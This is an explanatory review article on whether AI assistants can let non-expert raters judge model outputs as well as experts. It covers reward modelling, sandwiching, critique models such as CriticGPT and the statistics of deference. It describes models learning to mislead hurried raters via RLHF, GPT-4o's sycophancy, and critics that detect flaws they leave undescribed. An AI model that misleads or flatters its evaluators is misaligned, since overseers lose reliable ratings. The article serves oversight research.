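# Can AI assistance replace domain expertise in human raters?

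## Why raters are asked to judge work they do not fully understand

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to judge what those models write. Raters compare answers, flag errors and score quality, and developers use the results to train and test models. Finding raters was fairly easy when models mostly wrote short summaries and small talk. Models now write legal memos, medical advice and long computer programs, and a rater who could not have written a legal memo may well be unable to tell a sound one from a bad one. One proposed remedy is an AI assistant that points out flaws, looks up evidence or argues a case, while the rater makes the decision. Researchers have run experiments on such assistants since about 2022. Developers want to know whether a rater with an assistant can do the job of a specialist.

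### From a preference to a reward

Suppose a user asks how to take paracetamol for back pain, and a model writes two answers. Answer A recommends two 500 mg tablets every four hours, day and night, until the pain eases. Answer B recommends one or two tablets up to four times a day, never more than eight in 24 hours, and a visit to a pharmacist if the pain persists. A rater reads both and picks A. The recorded choice, "A is better than B", is called a preference label.

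Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use the labels to build a stand-in for the rater. This stand-in, the reward model, takes a question and an answer and returns one number, r. In the usual recipe, developers adjust it until this formula matches the choices in the data as closely as possible:

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

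If raters split evenly between two answers, the scores come out equal. If 80% choose A, A's score ends up about 1.4 points higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop, with scores that combine several signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them.

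The paracetamol example involves no pharmacist, and answer A is dangerous. Two tablets every four hours makes twelve a day, or 6 grams, where the usual adult limit is 4. The effect on the reward model depends on the kind of mistake raters make. If they slip at random, say one time in five, the safer answer still wins 80% of comparisons, the reward model still scores it higher, and more labels make the difference clearer. But if most raters never work out the daily total, and 70% of them prefer A because it is short and sounds decisive, the reward model scores A about 0.85 points above B. Ten times as many labels from similar raters would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A's higher score comes from its brisk tone and lack of a stated daily limit, not from the overdose itself, and training can carry both traits over to answers on quite different subjects.

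*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The first is the one developers want, which tracks correctness. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, often several per item, which costs too much for training at scale. The second, which developers can collect, comes from individual people in a hurry, who take shortcuts and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The third comes from a reward model that imitates those people and inherits their weaknesses. A language model can therefore score higher with both the reward model and the human raters without becoming more correct.

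It is less certain how much ordinary training leads models to mislead raters. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human judges while barely improving correctness, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in the code. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model was never given the story, and the language model was given so little of it that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The three researchers re-ran one setting with the full story and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the tests with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how far ordinary training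 leads models to do so.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The case shows that approval and quality can diverge in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism, because those users were not paid raters and several changes acted together.

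### What a domain expert adds

A domain expert is someone with training or long practice in the subject of the output. A pharmacist reading answer A knows to add up the daily dose first, because advice of this kind tends to go wrong there, and knows the 4-gram limit without looking it up. Expertise also helps raters compare how serious different flaws are. Answer B has a flaw too, because it doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. A non-expert who hears one complaint about each answer might call it a draw, but a pharmacist would see that answer A is plainly worse because it prescribes an overdose.

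Knowing where to look for errors may be the hardest part of expertise to pick up quickly. Wen and colleagues ran a pilot with the students who were to judge computer programs for them, all of whom had experience in the programming language Python. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The benchmark that supplied the problems uses about 34 tests per problem. The students were competent and had ten minutes per program, but many of them would have missed a bug that appeared only on awkward inputs.

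A non-expert is a rater without training in the subject being rated, however capable in general. A cardiologist who rates tax advice, for example, is a non-expert. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, found that people with more domain expertise succeeded more often, yet on coding tasks every major occupation did nearly as well as software engineers. Directing an AI is a different skill from rating one, but this finding is a reason to define expertise by task rather than by profession.

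### Who rates the leading models, and at what price

The first obstacle to staffing this work with specialists is its scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a risk report Anthropic published that August, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people.

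Developers are buying a lot of expertise in 2026. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge that supply coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to companies including OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed 150 dollars an hour. The highest rate appears in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than four million dollars a day, or about 133 dollars per person.

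Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which freelancers with software engineering backgrounds write a prompt, compare the code that two models produce, and choose the version they prefer. Two of them reported earning $280 per task, with each task taking about an hour. If each task yielded one preference label, 100,000 labels would cost $28 million and would cover only programming.

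The spending is partly a response to disappointment with ordinary ratings. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), by 科技迷M (2026), describes a worry that had spread through the industry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on such ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies now pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

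Some raters in 2026 are experts, but each knows a narrow field, and users ask about many. A developer who hires tax lawyers, cardiologists and compiler engineers still has to send each item to the right specialist and give that person enough time to judge it. And as models improve, on some tasks very few people can still judge the output without help. An AI assistant that let a capable generalist judge as well as a specialist would ease all of these problems, which explains the interest in building one.

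### What the assistant can provide

Assistance takes several forms, and the paracetamol answers are enough to show the differences:

- A critique is a written comment that points to a specific flaw: "Two tablets every four hours adds up to twelve a day, which is over the limit."
- Retrieved evidence is source text with no opinion attached, such as the line in the package leaflet that allows eight tablets in 24 hours. The rater still has to notice that answer A permits twelve.
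- An explanation sets out reasoning. It might describe how the liver clears paracetamol, and why a safe gap between doses does not guarantee a safe total for the day.
- A verdict is the assistant's own overall answer or rating: "Answer A is unsafe, confidence 94%."
- Opposing arguments come from two models, or from one model in two roles. One side points out that four hours really is the minimum gap on the packet. The other replies that the gap applies only within the daily maximum, and the rater decides between them. Researchers call this set-up debate.
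- Division into subtasks replaces "Which answer is better?" with smaller questions. How many tablets does answer A allow in a day? What is the maximum? Does the answer mention it?

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about them, and then rates each claim and the whole sentence. Because the steps are separate, the researchers could show raters some of the output and hide the rest.

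How an assistant presents its findings matters a good deal. In an earlier talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) observed that some ways of presenting them might be both more helpful and more leading. A quotation from the leaflet leaves nearly all the judging to the rater, while a verdict leaves very little, and a rater who copies the verdict contributes no judgement. Any of these forms can also be wrong. A critique, for example, can report a flaw that isn't there.

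### What a study would have to measure

To find out what an assistant is worth, researchers would ideally give the same items to five different judges and score each of them against answers they trust. The percentages here are invented:

| Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Non-expert without the assistant | 60% |
| Non-expert with the assistant | 75% |
| Expert without the assistant | 90% |
| Expert with the assistant | 93% |
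| Assistant alone | 80% |

On these figures, non-experts score 15 points higher with the tool than without it, but still 15 points lower than unassisted experts. Assistance therefore helps non-experts but does not substitute for expertise. A hurried reader could mistake an accurate report of the gain for evidence that assisted non-experts can replace experts.

The other two rows, for the assistant alone and the assisted expert, help readers avoid different mistakes. The assistant alone reaches 80%, so the developer in this example would have got better labels by dropping the non-expert, and the improvement from 60% to 75% might come entirely from people copying the assistant some of the time. The assisted expert matters because specialists can use the tool too. With the same help, the expert reaches 93% and the non-expert 75%, an 18-point difference that a company would want to know about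 when deciding whom to hire.

Most experiments on assisted raters have no expert group. Bridgers described the DeepMind project's aim as bringing raters and AI together up to the level of expert fact-checkers. The following year, Jain and colleagues published a study that scored raters without help, raters with various kinds of help, and the AI alone against reference labels from "high quality human raters", but it had no separate group of experts doing the same task under the same conditions. Reference labels cannot substitute for that group, because they are correct by definition and experts are not. If assisted non-experts agree with the reference labels 85% of the time, they nearly match specialists who would have scored 86% but fall far short of specialists who would have scored 99%, and a study without specialists cannot show which is the case.

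### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which does include experts. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The challenge is to get the less capable group, with help from the model, to reach the judgements that the more capable group would have made.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model while artificially barred from any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method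 and repeat the cycle. In one example, which Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent and come with plausible evidence, though Bowman and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed to work.

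Researchers ask raters to judge work they do not fully understand, even when experts are available, because the larger aim is scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. In future, some of those tasks may have no human experts, and then nobody could point out that the supervisors had been confidently wrong. Testing these methods on tasks that do have experts lets researchers count those failures. A company that only wants cheaper labels this year can use the same design to find out whether it still needs the specialist.

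Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design in two ways for their first experiment. Participants could chat with a fixed model but could not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Using answer keys made the experiment much easier to run, but the researchers acknowledge that without experts they could not easily measure the best result an expert could have got from the model.

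## What would have to be true for an assisted non-expert to equal an expert

The case for putting an assisted non-expert in an expert's place starts from the idea that confirming an error takes less effort than finding it. Finding the one faulty line in a long program can take hours, but confirming that a line is faulty once someone has pointed it out may take a minute. If a critique had named an awkward input that the Python students described earlier had not tried, they would only have had to run it.

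### Turning search into checking

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques, and stated that this approach assumes judging the assistant's contribution is simpler than judging the original answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had made a similar assumption about whole tasks. Its example is academic research, where writing an outstanding paper takes brilliance and deep knowledge of a field, while reviewers routinely assess papers. Because the reviewers are specialists too, the example supports the claim that judging is easier than producing, but not the claim that an outsider can judge.

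Both works also appeal to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. For example, no known method can take any road map and quickly find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP, and problems that are quick to solve form a class called P. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

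Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI's explanations help people decide only so far as they make its answer easier to check. For example, someone who has to say whether a large maze has a way through must search it, but someone who sees a highlighted route only has to follow it and look for crossed walls. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same benefit without any explanation. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, so the pattern may be clearer than a blind classification would have produced.

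### When the critique itself needs an expert

Anyone can check a trip around a map because the rules are short and complete, but work that needs an expert seldom has such rules. Suppose an assistant comments on the safer paracetamol answer from the previous section: "Regular paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, so the answer should ask about other medicines." A non-expert can look up the interaction and confirm it. It is much harder to look up whether leaving it out is a serious fault in a short reply about back pain, or whether it is worse than the other answer's faults. The rater still needs a pharmacist to judge that.

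Fok and Weld draw on psychological research on groups, which predates language models, for four conditions under which one member can convince the rest of a correct answer. The group must share a system of concepts and have enough information. The member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the members who couldn't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution. An assistant can supply information and explain an answer as many times as needed, but it can't guarantee that the rater will recognise a sound argument.

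A preference label also requires comparing two answers. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which one is nearest. They conjecture that highlighting a route to one exit would help little, while showing the shortest routes to all three would help a great deal. Similarly, a correct critique of answer A does not show that A is worse than B. An answer that receives no critique may still be flawed, because the assistant may have missed the flaw or, as later experiments suggest, failed to describe one it was capable of detecting.

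*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and reports human experiments in which people judged more accurately this way than by direct assessment, with similar effort. That is some evidence against the pessimistic view. But an easier task can still be too hard for a given rater. In a dispute over warfarin, for example, a rater may still need to know about the drug to judge the third round of criticism.

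Theory also limits what clever procedures can achieve. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. It treats each human judgement as a black box, which can be consulted but not inspected. Earlier results show that no efficient method can check every computation of this type. The paper therefore covers only robust computations, where the final answer stays the same even if a small share of the judgements change. If the final answer is false, more than that share of the judgements must be false, so once the model has committed to its list of judgements, random spot checks will probably catch a false one. If the share is 5%, sixty checks succeed at least 95% of the time. A legal conclusion that depends on a single clause is not robust, so spot checks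 would probably miss a mistake about that clause. Each spot check also still requires someone who can make that judgement correctly.

### Accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong

Whether a rater can check the assistant shows up in two separate figures. Let a be the share of items on which the assistant is right. Let q₁ be the rater's accuracy on those items, and q₀ the rater's accuracy on the items where the assistant is wrong. The rater's overall accuracy, h, is

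$$h = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

A rater who always accepts the assistant's verdict has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and so scores exactly a, the deference baseline. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many studies report a benefit from AI advice when the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by always following it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two more quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of all items on which the rater is right and the assistant wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the assistant is right and the rater wrong.

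$$\Omega = (1-a)\,q_0 \qquad R = a\,(1-q_1) \qquad h = a + \Omega - R$$

The last equation follows from the other definitions. It means a rater beats the deference baseline only if they correct more errors in the assistant's answers than they introduce.

One further number, φ, measures how far the two sets of errors coincide. It is the ordinary correlation between "the rater is wrong" and "the assistant is wrong". It equals zero when the errors are unrelated and one when they fall on exactly the same items:

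$$\varphi = (q_1 - q_0)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{h(1-h)}}$$

Now take 1,000 invented items, each a choice between two answers, of which the assistant gets 800 right.

| | Non-expert alone | Non-expert with assistant | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| q₀ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Right where the assistant is right (of 800) | 600 | 760 | 672 |
| Right where the assistant is wrong (of 200) | 120 | 60 | 148 |
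| Accuracy | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| Opportunity | 12% | 6% | 14.8% |
| Risk | 20% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Error correlation φ | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The tool raises the non-expert's score by ten points, to the level of the expert and two points above the deference baseline. But the expert corrects 148 of the assistant's 200 errors, while the assisted non-expert corrects 60, half as many as the same person corrected without help. Researchers who reported only accuracy could fairly conclude that assisted non-experts had matched experts. Shi and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can hold steady or rise while corrections disappear.

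Recognising that the assistant is wrong is enough to get an item right when there are only two possible answers, but not when there are more. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and who can always tell when it is right. Alone, one scores 80% and the other 50%. With the AI, they score 82% and 55%. Most of the gap remains because they still have to find the answer themselves on nine items out of ten.

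### Equal scores, different training data

The expert and the assisted non-expert each produce 180 wrong labels, but 140 of the non-expert's wrong labels repeat an error the assistant made, compared with only 52 of the expert's.

The difference matters most when the assistant's errors have a common cause. Suppose all 200 come from failing to add up daily doses. On these items, 70% of the assisted non-experts' labels favour the worse answer, the same split that put the dangerous paracetamol advice ahead in the previous section. Experts favour the better answer 74% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their labels puts that answer ahead. On the other 800 items, both groups usually prefer the better answer. A reward model would therefore learn a consistent mistake about doses only from the assisted non-experts' labels.

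This comparison assumes that the experts' errors are scattered. If a whole profession shares a blind spot, its labels will carry that blind spot into training too. Still, a language model can learn to exploit errors concentrated on one kind of answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper on critiques of code, warns more generally that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous behaviour.

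The assisted non-expert does have one advantage over the expert, which is being right more often when overruling the assistant. The non-expert overrules it on 100 items and is right on 60, while the expert overrules it on 276 and is right on 148, or 54%. A developer who accepted every correction would reach 82% accuracy with either rater. A developer who could settle each disagreement correctly, perhaps by paying for a longer review, would reach 86% with the assisted non-expert and 94.8% with the expert. The expert catches many more of the assistant's errors, but separating those valid corrections from the mistaken ones takes further work.

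Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on fixed rules that turn the stated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes or no. Any such rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same judge will sometimes do worse than the least accurate judge. This is true even if every judge's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Letting one judge overrule another only on obvious errors is guaranteed to avoid this. In the terms used here, it keeps the risk close to zero, so even a small opportunity is a gain. A non-expert could overrule an assistant in this way, provided that some of the assistant's errors are obvious to a non-expert.

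### Why more raters do not average the error away

Developers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. This works well when raters err independently, because the others usually outvote one rater's mistake. But when each rater is more likely than not to make the same mistake, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If every item were equally hard and raters erred independently, the three groups in the example would score as follows.

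| Raters per item | Non-experts alone | Non-experts with assistant | Experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 84% | 91% |
| 15 | 94% | 81% | 99% |

Three assisted raters do slightly better than one, because the vote removes their occasional slips on items the assistant got right. In larger panels, the vote mostly removes their corrections of the assistant's errors. On an item where each rater has a 30% chance of resisting the assistant's error, a majority of fifteen resists it only 5% of the time. As the panel grows, its verdicts converge on the assistant's and its accuracy settles at 80%. Fifteen unassisted non-experts do far better in this calculation.

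Real panels gain less than the table suggests, since people share misconceptions even without an assistant. In the fact-checking study described earlier, Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 unassisted ratings per sentence, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent and the items equally hard, five such raters would have reached about 90%. Voting can still distort a comparison if the panels differ in size. Shi and colleagues found that one of their unassisted groups had more than seven ratings per question because it included older data, while the assisted groups had about three. The extra votes alone made assistance look harmful, so the researchers removed the older ratings.

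### Sorting true flags from false ones

An assistant that writes critiques can miss a flaw or report one that isn't there. In the second case, the rater has to recognize that the criticism is wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't measure that task.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 170 of the faulty programs (85%) and 240 of the 800 clean ones (30%). Only 170 of its 410 flags, or 41%, are correct. A rater who follows the critic on every program labels 730 correctly, fewer than the 800 they would get right by calling every program clean.

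The rater's accuracy now depends on how well they separate true flags from false ones. Suppose a non-expert accepts 80% of the true flags and 60% of the false ones, because a confident paragraph about a memory error sounds plausible whether or not the error exists. That rater catches 136 bugs, marks 144 clean programs as buggy and scores 79.2%. An expert who accepts 90% of the true flags and 15% of the false ones catches 153 bugs, marks 36 clean programs as buggy and scores 91.7%. Both get the same flags from the critic, so the difference in their scores comes from how well they judge those flags. Neither will catch the 30 bugs the critic missed unless they also read the unflagged programs.

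Sorting a critic's correct flags from its false alarms gets harder as the models under review improve. The same critic's flags are right 74% of the time if half of all programs have bugs, but only 13% of the time if 5% do, even though it flags the same share of faulty programs and the same share of clean ones in both cases. An experiment that plants a bug in every program can measure how many bugs a critic catches, but not how raters would cope with false alarms on clean code.

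### Whether checking is worth the effort

A low q₀ may mean that raters cannot recognise the assistant's errors, or that they don't try. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) focus on the second possibility in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They describe over-reliance, which here means accepting wrong AI answers, as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

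In its simplest form the trade fits in one line. Accepting the verdict gives a correct label with probability a. Checking raises that probability to v and costs effort worth c. If a correct label earns a bonus b, checking pays when

$$(v-a)\,b > c$$

A bonus for correct answers gives raters who check badly little reason to check. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the bonus is 50 cents, a rater who checks perfectly raises accuracy from 80% to 100%, so checking is worth an average of ten cents per answer. The assisted non-expert in the earlier example raises accuracy only from 80% to 82%, so checking is worth one cent.

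Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 online participants, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid that was hard to solve alone. When the researchers instead wrote the route as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), it no longer reduced over-reliance. When they coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. In a final study, participants gave up more pay for route highlights on harder mazes,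 and more for highlights than for written directions, as the account predicts.

These results are encouraging for anyone who designs tools for raters, because companies can change effort and pay. But the researchers chose mazes partly because they require no specialist knowledge, and anyone who looks can see when a route crosses a wall. Their explanations also exposed every error, and they note that real systems do not provide such ideal explanations. A higher bonus will make a non-expert read a critique about drug interactions more slowly, but it won't teach them the pharmacology they need to judge it. Raters' beliefs about the system also matter. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of scalable oversight, suggests that evaluators are more likely to defer inappropriately when they think a system knows more than they do.

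That belief is often correct. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate whenever a person can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong on a particular item. By that standard, the non-expert in the example, who scores 72% alone, would be sensible to defer to an assistant that scores 80%. But the developer already has the assistant's verdicts, so it would gain nothing by paying the non-expert to repeat them.

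### When a person and a machine make a better pair

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a person's judgement adds enough to be worth having. They ask when a person and a machine together beat both two people and two machines. Let d be the strength of a judge's signal, meaning how clearly their confidence separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' underlying confidence. This ρ is related to φ but is not the same number, because φ counts only right and wrong answers. In a somewhat simplified notation, with H for human and M for machine, the strength r of each kind of pair is

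$$r_{HH} = d_H\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}} \qquad r_{MM} = d_M\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{MM}}}$$

$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\,d_H d_M\,\rho_{HM}}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}$$

A pair made up of one person and one machine beats both two people and two machines when its r is the largest of the three. If the person and the machine have equally strong signals, this happens when they agree with each other less than two people do and less than two machines do. If the signals are unequal, the weaker judge soon stops being useful. Steyvers and colleagues plotted the condition with correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. With those values, the mixed pair wins only if the person's signal is at most about 1.27 times as strong as the machine's, and the machine's is at most about 1.39 times as strong as the person's.

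They checked the theory against nearly 29,000 classifications by 145 people and the outputs of five image-recognition networks. In the observed results, too, mixed pairs came out ahead only within a fairly narrow band. Adding a less accurate partner could still help if it was not too much worse and made different mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) later adapted the same model to people and language models.

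The pictures were distorted photographs of cats, chairs and other everyday things, so every participant knew the subject matter. Participants gave their answers without seeing the machine's, and a statistical model fitted on images with known answers combined the two judgements. An assisted rater sees the machine's answer, or a critique that hints at it, which tends to make the two judgements more alike. With equal signals and the correlations above, the mixed pair loses its advantage over two unaided people once the correlation between its two judgements passes 0.62.

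## Experiments with written critiques and planted flaws

To measure whether critiques help raters catch errors, researchers need to know which errors an answer contains, and they often don't. If a rater reports nothing wrong, the answer may be sound or the rater may have missed something, and on a hard task the researchers may not be able to tell which. One solution is to plant an error. For example, someone changes a working calendar program so that it mishandles leap years, and records the change. The researchers then compare how many raters report that error with and without a critique.

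Planting a flaw gives a known answer about that flaw, but the rest of the program may contain other errors that nobody recorded. People also plant the kinds of errors they think of, and a language model may make different ones. A critic that does well on planted flaws could still do badly on the errors models make on their own, so the larger experiments test both.

### Flaws in summaries

The first demonstration, in 2022, used a task that requires no special knowledge. Saunders and colleagues gave contractors a text, a request such as "Summarize the story's setting", and a short answer to criticise. In one example, the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique points out that the setting is a video game.

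Contractors supplied the training data in rounds. They wrote summaries, then criticised summaries written by a model, then marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers trained a model to imitate all of these examples, without reinforcement learning. They deliberately used a single model so that it could use anything it had learned about judging summaries when it wrote critiques.

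In the experiment, contractors listed every criticism they could find of a summary, reading only as much of the source text as they needed. Assisted contractors also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. They listed about 50% more criticisms than unassisted contractors in roughly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and gave the summaries an average score of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

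Part of that increase could have come from contractors adopting bad critiques simply because they were on the screen. To check, the researchers had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. Other contractors found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writer of each misleading summary also judged every criticism of it. The share judged valid barely differed, at 73% without assistance and 71% with it, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

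This is good evidence that critiques help people find things they would have missed, but weaker evidence about expertise, because anyone who read the whole text carefully could have found these flaws. The contractors needed at most about ten minutes per summary, and the critiques mainly saved them reading. Minor criticisms, usually about missing information, increased the most, although serious ones also became more common. Even with help, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws.

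### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

A critic is of limited use if it can tell that an answer is bad but can't explain why. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model had this limitation by having it write two summaries and then choosing between them in two ways. The first used the model's own score for whether a summary contained flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the model could describe every flaw it detected, choosing by critique should work at least as well as choosing by score.

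On summaries, critiques did less well than the model's score, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Among artificial tasks, critiques also fell short of the score on logic puzzles but beat it on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The researchers offer a harmless explanation for part of the gap on summaries. A model might recognise the style of a contractor who often writes flawed summaries, and mark a summary down without detecting any particular flaw.

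Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI researchers again compared detecting flaws with describing them, this time in computer programs. They trained separate models to tell sabotaged programs from untouched ones. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a detector's score is a poor guide to what a model could point out, although the result with summaries suggests that critiques can leave things out too.

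### Training a critic on sabotaged programs

That later project, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, produced CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. As the first step in its training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. In one example, a function should create several separate empty lists, but the edited version creates several references to one list, so adding an item to any of them adds it to all.

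The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in review, and tested the bug on an existing critic. OpenAI instructed contractors to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the sabotaged program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or raised trivial or imaginary ones, and also gave it an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

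Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a bug they already knew about. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on programs without planted bugs, the critics did much worse in automated tests.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote critiques by hand. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

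On programs with planted bugs, other contractors preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural errors the figure for CriticGPT was 63%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but it is biased towards errors that people can find, because the natural errors came from answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault. They were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to catch. These results don't show how CriticGPT would compare with people on natural errors that every rater had overlooked.

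The researchers found that CriticGPT had adapted to the planted bugs. Before they added the search described below, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its performance relative to ordinary ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural errors.

Raters may also prefer a critique for reasons other than its correctness. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025) reports a comparison in which four judges ranked a comment from ChatGPT alongside the three best human comments on the same code. They significantly preferred ChatGPT's comment, even to the answer marked as accepted on the original website. ChatGPT's comments were noticeably more polished in their wording, and although the researchers tried to control for style, some of the preference may be for good prose.

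### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

A critic that lists ten possible problems is more likely to include the real one than a critic that lists two. It is also more likely to include complaints that are trivial or false. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It makes the critic quote a piece of the program and comment on it, and generates four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic quote another piece, and repeats this for four rounds. That yields 28 candidate critiques, from which the procedure picks the one with the highest total

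$$S = r + \lambda n$$

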